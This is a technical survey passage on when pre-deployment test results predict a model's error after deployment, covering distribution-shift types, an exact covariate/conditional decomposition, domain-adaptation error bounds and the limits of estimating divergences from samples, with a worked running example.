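# When Pre-Deployment Test Results Predict Performance After Deployment

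## How test and deployment distributions differ

People usually trust a pre-deployment test because, if the test cases are a random sample of the cases that come up in use, a model's average error on the test will be close to its average error in use. Test cases are rarely such a sample. A hospital tests a diagnostic model on last year's patients and applies it to next year's. A company tests a chatbot on questions that its staff wrote, and then the public asks other questions. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job. It was right for 70% of West Virginians outside the training data and 61% of people in Maryland.

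### Risk under two distributions

Let P be the test distribution, from which the evaluator draws test cases, and let Q be the deployment distribution, the distribution of cases the model receives in use. Many papers call P the source and Q the target. Some, such as *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), confusingly call Q the "test distribution", meaning the data a model receives after training rather than a test before release.

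Each case consists of an input x and an outcome y, such as a question and its correct answer. Nobody retrains the model between the test and deployment. A loss function measures how badly the model did on each case. The simplest is 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) defines a model's risk under a distribution as its expected loss there, so with 0-1 loss the risk is the error rate. The same definition covers bad behaviour. If x is a conversation up to the user's latest message, and the loss is 1 when a grader finds that the reply deceives the user and 0 otherwise, then the risk is the rate of deception. R(P) is the risk under the test distribution, and R(Q) is the risk under the deployment distribution.

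Suppose a model gets 5% of short questions and 30% of long ones wrong. If 80% of test questions are short, the measured error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. If only half the questions in deployment are short, the error rate rises to 17.5%. If the long questions in deployment are also harder than those in the test, so that the model gets 40% of them wrong, the error rate rises to 22.5%.

| | Share of short questions | Error on short | Error on long | Overall error |
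|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 80% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Deployment, new mix only | 50% | 5% | 30% | 17.5% |
| Deployment, new mix and harder long questions | 50% | 5% | 40% | 22.5% |

### Too few cases, or the wrong ones

A test result can miss the deployment error for two unrelated reasons, and only one of them goes away with a bigger test.

The evaluator observes only the average loss over the n test cases, not R(P) itself. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from its expectation. For one fixed model with 0-1 loss, the measured error is within √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n)) of R(P) with probability at least 95%. With 1,000 cases that is 4.3 percentage points, and with 100,000 cases it is 0.43. This is sampling error, which more test cases can reduce. But as Kouw and Loog point out, the inequality does not bound the risk under a different distribution. In the running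 example, a test of 100,000 questions gives a very precise estimate of 10%, while the error in use is 17.5% or 22.5%.

Measurements made after release have sampling error too, so one disappointing month does not by itself show that the distribution has shifted. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024), which studies whether experimental findings carry over from one research site to another, expresses the gap between two sites' measured results as the sum of the sampling error at each site and the shift between the underlying distributions.

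For rare behaviours, sampling can matter more than all the other differences between test and deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how often OpenAI's models would misbehave once released, and sets the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 representative conversations would contain no instance of a behaviour this rare about three times in four. A test made up of prompts picked to provoke the behaviour will contain many instances, but it can't show how often the behaviour will occur in deployment.

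### Covariate, conditional and label shift

One can describe a distribution over cases either by how often each input occurs and how outcomes are distributed given the input, or by how often each outcome occurs and how inputs are distributed given the outcome. In the standard kinds of shift, one part of such a description changes between testing and deployment while the other stays the same.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs (covariates) changes but the distribution of outcomes given the input stays the same. Kouw and Loog describe a survey on whether a city is overpopulated. An interviewer on the main square mostly meets people who live in the crowded centre, and many of them say yes. Going door to door would produce a different total, even though each resident would give the same answer in either survey. The 17.5% in the running example comes from covariate shift alone.

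Conditional shift is a change in the distribution of outcomes given the input. Much of the literature calls it concept shift or concept drift. In another of Kouw and Loog's cases, a model predicts from a patient's age, general health and severity of flu whether the illness will end in remission or complications. If the clinic later counts more conditions as complications, the correct answer for the same patient can change. The harder long questions in the running example are also a conditional shift, because the input is still described as "long" but the model's error on long questions has changed.

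Whether a shift counts as covariate or conditional depends on what the evaluator records about the input. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left education out of their employment model. People in Maryland are on average better educated than people in West Virginia, so people who looked identical in the data had jobs at different rates in the two states, and the drop in accuracy appeared as conditional shift. A new model, trained on West Virginia data with education included, reached 70% in Maryland. In the running example, an evaluator who never recorded question length would have to attribute the entire rise from 10% to 22.5% to conditional shift. An evaluator who recorded both length and topic might find that the harder long questions were mostly legal ones, which the test contained too few of, and could then reclassify part of the conditional shift as covariate shift.

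Label shift occurs when the frequencies of the outcomes change but the distribution of inputs given the outcome stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of pneumonia, which is much more common in January than in August but produces the same symptoms in both months. Label shift normally causes conditional shift as well. Suppose that 90% of patients with pneumonia cough and 10% of other patients do. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient who coughs has a 0.9% probability of having it. If 5% have it, a patient with the same cough has a 32% probability.

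Each kind of shift is an assumption about what stays fixed, and more than one can hold at once. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, a 2023 study of methods for estimating class frequencies, notes that the usual definitions of label shift and covariate shift overlap. For example, if the input fully determines the outcome, a change in the class frequencies is both. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) argues that, under its assumptions, label shift and covariate shift cannot be distinguished from data alone, so telling them apart requires knowing how the cases arise. Lipton and colleagues find label shift plausible in diagnosis, for instance, because diseases cause symptoms.

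All of this also requires overlap, which means that every input that can occur in deployment can also occur in the test. If the test had contained only short questions, the measured error would have been 5%, and no analysis of the results could have revealed the 30% error on long ones. Cai and colleagues state more generally that one can compare a model's error on P with its error on Q only at inputs that both distributions contain. Overlap is a matter of degree. A test with one long question among 1,000 more or less satisfies the definition but is useless for estimating the error on long questions.

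### An exact split of the difference

Given overlap, the gap between test and deployment risk splits exactly into a part due to the inputs and a part due to everything else. Let P(x) and Q(x) be the shares of input x in the test and in deployment. Let e(x) be the model's average loss on input x under P, and e′(x) its average loss on the same input under Q. Then

R(P) = Σ P(x) e(x) and R(Q) = Σ Q(x) e′(x),

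where the sums run over all inputs (for continuous inputs, read integrals). Now consider a hybrid, Σ Q(x) e(x), which is the risk that the old errors would produce on the new inputs. Subtract it from R(Q), add it back, and collect terms:

R(Q) − R(P) = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] e(x) + Σ Q(x) [e′(x) − e(x)].

The sum with e(x) outside the bracket is the covariate term. It equals the old error per input averaged over the new inputs, minus the same error averaged over the old inputs. The other sum is the conditional term, which equals the change in error per input averaged over the new inputs. Jin and colleagues use this identity for treatment effects, and it holds for any loss.

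In the running example, the hybrid is the 17.5% in the middle row of the table. Short questions contribute (0.5 − 0.8) × 5 = −1.5 points to the covariate term and long questions contribute (0.5 − 0.2) × 30 = 9 points, for a total of 7.5 points. The conditional term is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (40 − 30) = 5 points. The two terms add up to the full rise of 12.5 points.

The covariate term depends on both how much the mix of inputs moved and how unevenly the model errs. In the example it equals 0.3 × (30 − 5), the change in the share of long questions times the difference in error between long and short questions. If the model erred equally often on both, the covariate term would be zero however far the mix moved. A statistical test that detects a large change in the inputs therefore does not by itself establish a loss of performance. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*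 (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about variables that matter little to the algorithm. The covariate and conditional terms can also cancel, so a test score that matches the score in use is weak evidence that nothing has shifted. If the long questions in use were easier than those in the test, with an error of 15%, the covariate term would still be +7.5, the conditional term would be −7.5, and the deployment error would be exactly 10%, the same as in the test.

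Econometricians know a version of this identity as the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, after papers of 1955 and 1973, and use it to explain why an average differs between two populations. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*, give the example of an official who wants to know whether two hospitals have different death rates because one has easier patients or better care. They also stress that the split depends on the order of the swaps. If the errors change first and the inputs second, the conditional term in the running example is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points and the covariate term is 10.5, though the total is 12.5 in either order.

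Quintero and colleagues see no general reason to prefer one order when explaining a gap after the fact. For forecasting, there is a reason to swap the inputs first, because the covariate term then contains only the old errors e(x), which the test measures. Swapping the errors first would put e′(x) in both terms, and nobody has measured e′(x) before release.

### Level, ranking and direction

Tests can be used to predict different things about deployment. The most demanding use is to predict the level of error, such as whether it will be near 10%. A buyer with several candidates may need only the ranking, to find the model with the lowest risk under Q. A developer replacing one model with the next may need only the direction of change, meaning whether errors or some bad behaviour will become more or less common. Yu and colleagues draw part of this distinction when they separate selecting the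 best model from deciding whether a given model is usable. Williams and colleagues draw another part by scoring their forecasts separately for direction and for how close the predicted rate came to the real one.

Accurate predictions of every model's performance level also give the correct ranking, but a ranking can hold even when the predicted levels are far off. If one model errs less than another on every kind of input, it stays ahead under any covariate shift. If each model is better on some kinds of input, the order can reverse. For example, suppose a rival to the model in the running example errs on 8% of short questions and 20% of long ones. Its error rate on the test is 10.4%, slightly higher than the original model's 10%. On the deployment mix, its error rate is 14% and the original's is 17.5%, even with no conditional shift.

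Predicting whether error will rise or fall when a new model replaces an old one takes more than ranking the two, because they may not have the same users. Suppose the new model errs on 4% of short questions and 24% of long ones, and is better than the original on both. Its test error is 8%, and on the original's deployment mix it would be 14%. But if people find the new model more capable and bring it 80% long questions, its error in use is 20%, up from the original's 17.5%. A prediction that error would fall is then wrong, even though the test ranked the two models correctly.

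### What an evaluator could know before release

The evaluator can estimate the 5%, the 30% and the 80% in the running example from the test, if they record the length of each question and include enough long ones. In a test of 1,000 questions, only 200 are long, so the estimate of 30% is accurate to within about six percentage points.

The evaluator can estimate the 50% share of short questions in deployment from inputs drawn from Q, without knowing the correct answers. These inputs can come from a pilot or from logs of an earlier version of the product, so long as the users of the new model resemble the users of the old one. The evaluator can then calculate the covariate term of 7.5 points and the projected error of 17.5% before anyone uses the model. One way is to weight each test case by the ratio of its input's probability in deployment to its probability in the test, known as its importance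 weight.

Estimating the 40%, however, requires deployment labels, meaning correct outcomes or grades for cases drawn from Q. No number of inputs alone is enough. Without the 40%, the evaluator cannot calculate the 5-point conditional term or the final 22.5%. Jin and colleagues describe having full data from P but only inputs from Q as typical.

Language models partly avoid this constraint, because an automatic grader can often judge a reply without waiting for events in the world. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off at a user's message, had the candidate model write the next reply, and graded it. This lets evaluators test a model before release on inputs close to those it will see in deployment. They still have to guess how the new model's users will differ from the earlier model's, and how much the simulated setting, including any tools the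 model calls, differs from the real one.

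## Theory: bounds on deployment error

An evaluator who knows the test error and has some unlabelled deployment inputs may be able to calculate an upper bound on the deployment error, though not the error itself. Learning theorists have derived such bounds since 2006, mostly for domain adaptation, which means training a classifier on one distribution so that it works on another. The bounds also apply to testing, because most of them hold for every classifier in some class, regardless of its training data.

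### Adding the distance between the distributions

The crudest bound on the deployment error is the test error plus a measure of how far apart the test and deployment distributions are. One such measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In the running example, if the mix of questions within each length stays the same, that event is that a question is long. Its probability is 20% in the test and 50% in deployment, so the total variation distance is 30 percentage points. The L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all inputs, is always twice the total variation distance. Here it is 60 points, 30 for short questions plus 30 for long ones.

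Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the L1 distance in a bound for binary classification, where every outcome is 0 or 1, as with yes-or-no questions. Let f(x) be the probability that the correct answer to question x is yes in the test, and f′(x) the same probability in deployment. Their Theorem 1 is

R(Q) ≤ R(P) + d₁(P, Q) + min{ E_P|f(x) − f′(x)|, E_Q|f(x) − f′(x)| },

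where d₁ is the L1 distance, and E_P and E_Q are averages over test and deployment inputs. The expression in braces is the difference in labelling, which is zero when there is no conditional shift.

The theorem follows from splitting R(Q) − R(P) exactly into a covariate term and a conditional term. The covariate term, Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] e(x), is at most the total variation distance, which it reaches when the model errs on every input that becomes more common and on none that becomes rarer. The conditional term is at most the average change in labelling, because the model's output on a given input stays the same and its error there can change only as much as the correct answer does. Changing the input distribution before the errors averages this change over Q, and the reverse order averages it over P. Both orders are valid, so the theorem uses the smaller average.

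The distance d₁ is twice the total variation distance. This derivation requires only the total variation distance itself, so replacing d₁ with it gives a tighter bound. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies the tighter bound to language models that either answer a reasoning problem or abstain. Their expected failure rate in deployment exceeds their rate on the test distribution by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions.

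Without conditional shift, Theorem 1 gives an upper bound of 10 + 60 = 70% on the deployment error in the running example, and the sharper version gives 10 + 30 = 40%. The actual error is 17.5%.

Ben-David and colleagues give two reasons for seeking a measure other than the L1 distance. First, the L1 distance cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Second, it covers every possible event, including many that have nothing to do with the mistakes a given kind of classifier can make.

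### Counting only the events that classifiers can pick out

Let H be a class of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers on nine features of a question. Each classifier h in H picks out the set of inputs on which its output is 1. The H-divergence is twice the largest difference in probability between the two distributions over these sets:

d_H(P, Q) = 2 max |P(h(x) = 1) − Q(h(x) = 1)|, over all h in H.

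(Strictly, this is a supremum, since there may be no largest value.) The H-divergence between any two distributions is zero if H contains only the classifiers that always output 0 or always output 1, and it equals the L1 distance if H contains every classifier.

A model errs where its output differs from the correct answer, so the events that matter for a bound on error are disagreements. Ben-David and colleagues therefore define a second class, HΔH, with one classifier for each pair in H. It outputs 1 exactly where the pair disagree. The HΔH-divergence is

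d_HΔH(P, Q) = 2 max |P(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − Q(h(x) ≠ h′(x))|, over all h and h′ in H.

An evaluator can approximate such divergences from unlabelled inputs, by training a classifier to tell test inputs from deployment inputs.

The last term in the bound is the joint error, λ. Let h* be the classifier in H with the smallest sum of test error and deployment error; λ is that sum. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both distributions, so a good test score is poor evidence about deployment. λ replaces the labelling-difference term from Theorem 1, and measuring λ requires deployment labels.

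Theorem 2, leaving aside sampling error, is that for every classifier h in H,

R(Q) ≤ R(P) + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ.

The proof uses the triangle inequality for classification error. If h is wrong on a case, either h* is also wrong or h and h* disagree. Let y denote the correct answer, and let P(h ≠ y) denote the probability under P that h and y differ.

1. In deployment, the triangle inequality gives Q(h ≠ y) ≤ Q(h* ≠ y) + Q(h ≠ h*).
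2. Both h and h* are in H, so their rate of disagreement changes by at most half the HΔH-divergence between test and deployment: Q(h ≠ h*) ≤ P(h ≠ h*) + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q).
3. In the test, h and h* cannot disagree unless at least one of them is wrong: P(h ≠ h*) ≤ P(h ≠ y) + P(h* ≠ y).
4. Putting these together, R(Q) ≤ P(h ≠ y) + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q) + P(h* ≠ y) + Q(h* ≠ y). P(h ≠ y) is R(P), and the errors of h* add up to λ.

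In the running example, suppose H contains a classifier that always answers yes and another that answers yes only to short questions. They disagree on exactly the long questions, so half the HΔH-divergence is 30 points, the same as the total variation distance. If the best classifier in H errs on 2% of questions of either length, λ is 2 + 2 = 4% and the bound is 10 + 30 + 4 = 44%.

The evaluator has only samples of inputs, and the cost of this depends on the VC dimension of H, the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers on nine features have a VC dimension of 10. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution and VC dimension d, the full Theorem 2 uses the divergence measured between the samples and adds

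4 √((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m),

and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For d = 10 and 95% confidence, this adds about 57 points when m is 10,000 and about 20 when m is 100,000. It is twice as much as the proof requires, because the lemma behind it covers the whole divergence and the theorem uses only half. Halving it gives 28 and 10 points.

| Bound in the running example | Calculation | Limit on deployment error |
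|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1, L1 distance | 10 + 60 | 70% |
| Theorem 1, total variation | 10 + 30 | 40% |
| Theorem 2, divergence known exactly | 10 + 30 + 4 | 44% |
| Theorem 2, 100,000 inputs from each side | 10 + 30 + 4 + 20 | 64% |
| Theorem 2, 10,000 inputs from each side | 10 + 30 + 4 + 57 | 101% |
| True deployment error | | 17.5% |

The last two bounds assume that the divergence measured on the samples equals the true divergence. Theorists call a bound like the 101% bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%.

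### Losses other than right and wrong

0-1 loss does not suit a model that predicts a quantity, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extend the theory to other losses with the discrepancy distance. For a loss L, it is

disc_L(P, Q) = max |E_P L(h(x), h′(x)) − E_Q L(h(x), h′(x))|, over all h and h′ in H.

If two predictors in H differ by one day on average for test patients and by three days for deployment patients, the discrepancy distance for absolute error is at least two days. With 0-1 loss, the discrepancy distance equals half the HΔH-divergence.

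Mansour and colleagues also rearrange the bound. Let h_P be the predictor in H with the lowest risk in the test and h_Q the one with the lowest risk in deployment. (Their own paper uses the letters P and Q the other way round.) For a symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality, as absolute error does and squared error does not,

R(Q) ≤ (deployment risk of h_Q) + E_P L(h, h_P) + disc_L(P, Q) + E_P L(h_P, h_Q).

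The bound of Mansour and colleagues differs most clearly from Theorem 2 in the extreme case where H contains only the model itself. The discrepancy distance is then zero. In the running example, λ is 10 + 17.5 = 27.5%, so Theorem 2 gives 37.5%. The bound of Mansour and colleagues gives exactly 17.5%, but only because one of its terms is the deployment risk of h_Q, which is now the model's own deployment error, so an evaluator would have to know that error already to compute the bound. In less extreme cases either bound can be lower, and both contain terms that require deployment labels.

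### Why the bounds are so loose

Some of the slack arises because the bound adds the same distance whatever the test error is. The covariate term reaches 30 points only if the model gets every long question wrong and every short one right, which would make its test error 20%, not 10%. The worst case for a model with a 10% test error is to get half of the long questions wrong and every short one right, which gives a deployment error of 25%. This is the test error multiplied by the largest importance weight, 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Bounds based on the Rényi divergence, which summarises the size of the importance weights, also multiply rather than add.

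The bounds also allow for the worst case by using the event whose probability changes most. In the example, that event is the question being long. But the relevant event is the model being wrong, and its probability rises by only 7.5 points without conditional shift.

Theorem 2 has to hold for every classifier in H, so it uses the pair of classifiers whose disagreement rate changes most between testing and deployment, even if neither resembles the model under test. Suppose that every test question is dated 2026 and every deployment question is dated 2027, and that H contains a classifier that always answers yes and one that answers yes only to questions dated 2026. Their disagreement rate rises from 0% in testing to 100% in deployment, so half the HΔH-divergence is 100 points. The bound is then vacuous, even if the model under test ignores dates and its error has not changed.

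Real data can come close to this. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares calm and crisis periods in ten global stock indices and puts half the HΔH-divergence between them at 0.93, where 1 is perfect separation. The paper gets a smaller penalty by multiplying this figure by the change in the share of crisis periods. In the running example, short and long questions are perfectly separable and the share of long ones changes by 0.3, so the same calculation gives a penalty of 0.3 × 1. For the stock indices, the penalty had a correlation of 0.73 with the gap in performance when the calculation used the share of crises that actually followed. The correlation was 0.08 when it used training data alone, because the future share of crises was hard to predict.

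In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) argue that theory of this kind is often too pessimistic, since many models work well on distributions far from their training data. In one of their examples, the correct label of a point in the plane depends only on its vertical position, and the deployment points lie at horizontal positions where there were no training points. Judged by divergence measures, transfer should be hard, yet a classifier that uses only the vertical position is just as accurate on the deployment points. Choosing that classifier, however, requires knowing that the vertical position is the right feature. In another of their examples, the horizontal and vertical positions fit the labelled data equally well, and only deployment labels can show which one still predicts the label after deployment.

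### Matching the inputs is not enough

A large divergence makes the bound useless, but reducing it by making the two sets of inputs look alike does not guarantee low deployment error. Many domain adaptation methods train a network to represent inputs so that the two distributions are indistinguishable. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes et al., 2019) constructs a simple case in which these representations match perfectly and the test error is zero, but the deployment error is 100%.

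The test inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is 1 for those above −½. The deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is 1 for those below 1½. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ is right on every case in both distributions, so if H contains it, λ is zero.

Adding 1 to every test input and subtracting 1 from every deployment input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so every divergence between them is zero. But the correct label is now 1 for test inputs above ½ and for deployment inputs below ½, and 0 for the rest. Any output a classifier gives at a point is right in one distribution and wrong in the other. Its two error rates always add up to 100%, so lowering its test error raises its deployment error.

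Theorem 2 still holds, because λ has risen from 0 to 100%. An evaluator without deployment labels cannot see that rise, only a perfect test score and perfectly matched inputs. The transformation caused the problem by discarding the sign of the original number, which was the only fact that mattered. Leaving education out of Cai and colleagues' employment model similarly turned a difference between people into a conditional shift. Matched inputs are therefore reassuring only if the description of the inputs keeps whatever the correct answer depends on.

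### Bounds for one fixed model

An evaluator needs a bound only for the model about to be released, not for every classifier in a class. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (Acuna, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves that a discrepancy never gets larger when one of its two classifiers is fixed. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) uses this idea to derive a bound that people can calculate for neural networks.

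For a fixed model h and any other classifier h′, the disagreement discrepancy is their rate of disagreement in deployment minus their rate of disagreement in the test:

Δ(h, h′) = Q(h ≠ h′) − P(h ≠ h′).

If h′ were always correct, Δ would equal R(Q) − R(P). Nobody has such a classifier, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a substitute, called a critic, to make Δ as large as possible. They assume that the critic's Δ is at least as large as a perfect classifier's, because only the critic is built to contradict this particular model. They also assume that the same rule determines the correct answers in both distributions, which excludes conditional shift.

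The critic is a linear classifier that takes as its input either the model's internal features or its logits, the scores that the model gives to each class. The evaluator trains it to agree with the model on test inputs and to disagree with it on deployment inputs, repeats this from several starting points, and keeps the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out inputs. With n_P test cases and n_Q deployment inputs, the bound is

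R(Q) ≤ measured test error + measured Δ + √((n_P + 4n_Q) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_P n_Q)).

With 10,000 cases from each side and 95% confidence, the square root is 2.7 points, compared with 57 for the corresponding term in Theorem 2. It is much smaller because the held-out cases are used to evaluate only one critic, so it does not depend on the VC dimension.

This does not help much in the running example. A critic that can recognise long questions will disagree with the model on all of them and agree on the short ones, so Δ is 30 points and the limit is again 40%, plus sampling error. It helps more when critics are too simple to disagree with the model this selectively. In one of Rosenfeld and Garg's two-dimensional examples, a classifier can separate test points from deployment points perfectly, which makes the bounds from H- and HΔH-divergence vacuous. But a straight boundary that agrees with the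 model on the test points can disagree with it on at most about half of the deployment points, so the new limit is about 50%.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested how tight the bound is on 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. When they computed it from logits and left out models trained to make the two distributions indistinguishable, the bound held in 99% of cases and differed from the true error by 15 percentage points on average. With a gap of that size, a model with a true error of 17.5% would have a bound of 32.5%. When they used all the features instead, the bound always held but was off by 28 points. Dropping the sampling term reduced the gap to 8 points, but the bound then held in only 76% of cases.

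The bound from logits held in only 75% of cases for models trained to make the distributions indistinguishable. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected the bound to be less reliable for these models, because such training removes the differences that a critic needs. The example of Zhao and colleagues is the extreme case. Every critic has a discrepancy of zero once the inputs match. For a model with a perfect test score, the bound is therefore 0% plus sampling error, while the true error is 100%.

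Rosenfeld and Garg's training loss pushes the critic's score for the model's chosen class below the average score of the other classes, although disagreement requires only that one other class score higher. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, a critic can minimise this loss perfectly and still miss the largest discrepancy, which makes the bound too low. The paper's replacement loss only pushes down the critic's probability for the model's chosen class. It found a larger discrepancy than the original loss did in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model.

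Marchant and colleagues also found that, with either loss, the bound fails more often than it should when the evaluator asks for high confidence. Rosenfeld and Garg had reported no such excess. The choice of models may explain part of the difference, since Rosenfeld and Garg's check excluded models trained to hide the shift, while Marchant and colleagues included them among their 130 combinations.

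Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, try to tighten the bound. Where test and deployment inputs overlap, the original method trains the critic both to agree and to disagree with the model, and they reduce the pressure to disagree there. On image datasets and one dataset of online comments, this cut the average gap from 15 points to 12, but the share of cases where the bound held fell from 99% to 93%. Their bound assumes that the model's errors in the region of overlap contribute no more to deployment error than to test error. The running example violates this assumption if both lengths count as overlap, because the error over that region rises from 10% to 17.5%. They also derive a version of Rosenfeld and Garg's bound that allows conditional shift, which again includes λ.

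*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a condition to impose during training instead. For every classifier f in the class, the model should disagree with f on deployment inputs no more often than f errs on the labelled data, apart from a small excess. Labelled data from P and unlabelled inputs from Q are enough to check this. Applying the condition to h* and then using the triangle inequality bounds the deployment error by λ, which remains unknown, plus the excess, with no separate terms for test error or divergence.

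### Guarantees for language models

These fixed-model bounds are for classifiers. Mishra and Liu leave language models to future work, because disagreement and overlap are harder to define for free text. There are non-vacuous guarantees for language models from 2026, but the main ones assume that the distribution stays the same.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the prediction loss of two small, older models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B. With 200,000 calibration samples, the bound for GPT-2 Small is 14.84 bits, slightly below the 15.62 bits of random guessing, while the measured loss is 7.37 bits. With 32,000 samples, the bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than random guessing. The bounds for Gemma-2B are 13.60 and 15.42 bits, compared with 17.97 bits for random guessing. Even without distribution shift, these bounds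 are at least about twice the measured loss.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives non-vacuous certificates for models that grade other models' outputs, including on a dataset of jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. Each certificate covers one combination of prompt distribution, generating model and sampling settings. If any of these changes, the evaluator needs a labelled sample from the new distribution to compute a new certificate.

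In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested conformal risk control on six open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The method uses graded examples to decide when a model should abstain, so that the expected loss stays below a chosen target. When the method was moved from one dataset to another, the loss exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers, and adaptive versions did no better at any setting tested. A monitor that received the correct outcome for every deployment case gave no false assurances, because it certified none of the 16 transfers.

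## Theory: which terms can be estimated from data

An evaluator can estimate the distance between the test and deployment input distributions from unlabelled inputs alone, although some distance measures are much harder to estimate from samples than others. The joint error λ and the conditional term depend on the correct answers in deployment, so without further assumptions an evaluator cannot estimate them from any number of unlabelled inputs.

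### Total variation distance

Counting how often each input occurs in a sample from each distribution gives a good estimate of the total variation distance when there are only a handful of possible inputs, but it fails for free-text questions. Suppose an evaluator collects 10,000 test questions and 10,000 deployment questions, and no two have the same wording. Counting gives a distance of 100 points because no question occurs in both samples, while the true distance in the running example is 30 points. Counting would also give 100 points for two samples from the same distribution if no question occurred in both.

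Batu, Fortnow and colleagues (2000), in *Testing that distributions are close*, asked how many samples it takes to compare two distributions over n possible inputs without knowing anything about their structure. Estimating each distribution separately takes a number at least proportional to n. They found a cheaper test for an easier problem, which is to tell distributions that are almost identical from distributions whose L1 distance exceeds a chosen threshold. The test counts collisions, meaning pairs of draws that turn out to be the same input, and relies on the identity

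Σ [P(x) − Q(x)]² = Σ P(x)² + Σ Q(x)² − 2 Σ P(x)Q(x).

The left side is the squared L2 distance between P and Q. On the right, Σ P(x)² is the probability that two test inputs are identical, Σ Q(x)² is the same probability for two deployment inputs, and Σ P(x)Q(x) is the probability that a test input and a deployment input are identical. The number of samples needed to estimate the L2 distance does not grow with n.

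The L2 distance can be tiny even when two distributions do not overlap. If the test draws evenly from one million questions and deployment draws evenly from a different million, the total variation distance is 100 points but the L2 distance is 0.0014. Testing the L1 distance takes roughly n^(2/3) samples, where n is the number of possible questions, and no test can work with a number of samples that grows more slowly. The journal version, *Testing closeness of discrete distributions*, credits this limit to Valiant. Forty yes-or-no features can describe about a trillion different questions, for which n^(2/3) is about 100 million.

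Test and deployment inputs are easy to compare if they are grouped. If the evaluator records only whether each question is short or long, 10,000 questions each from testing and deployment are enough to estimate the difference in the share of long questions to within about two percentage points. But this leaves out any difference within the groups, so the result is only a lower limit on the full distance.

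### KL divergence

Some bounds use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which is the average logarithm of the importance weight over deployment inputs:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)).

In the running example, the KL divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.22. The total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), which is 33 points here, close to the true distance of 30.

McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that nobody can use a modest sample to certify a large KL divergence. Suppose a method uses N test inputs to compute a lower bound on the divergence, and the bound is correct with probability at least 1 − δ for any two distributions. Then, with probability at least 1 − 4δ, the bound is at most ln N. This holds even if the evaluator knows the exact probability of every deployment input.

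The proof replaces the test distribution P with a mixture that draws from P with probability 1 − 1/N and from the deployment distribution Q with probability 1/N. Every input has at least 1/N of its deployment probability under this mixture, so no importance weight exceeds N and the KL divergence is at most ln N. But if N inputs are drawn from the mixture, there is at least a one in four chance that they all come from P, and the sample then looks exactly like one drawn from P alone. A method that often certified a divergence above ln N on samples from P would therefore also do so too often on samples from the mixture, where the divergence is not that large.

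The limit is 9.2 with 10,000 test inputs and 13.8 with a million. Certifying a divergence of 100 would take about 10⁴³ inputs. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the corresponding limit for an evaluator who has samples from both distributions. McAllester and Stratos accept that estimators without guarantees can be useful in practice.

To bound the deployment error, an evaluator needs an upper bound on the divergence, but no finite upper bound can be obtained from samples for arbitrary distributions. If one deployment question in a billion is of a kind that never occurs in the test, the KL divergence is infinite, yet a sample of ordinary size would almost never include such a question.

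### Training a domain classifier

The H-divergence is easier to estimate because it depends only on the events that a limited class of classifiers can pick out.

1. Collect equal numbers of test and deployment inputs, and label each one with the distribution it came from.
2. Train a classifier from H on some of them to predict this label. This is the domain classifier.
3. Measure its accuracy, a, on the rest. The estimated divergence is 2(2a − 1).

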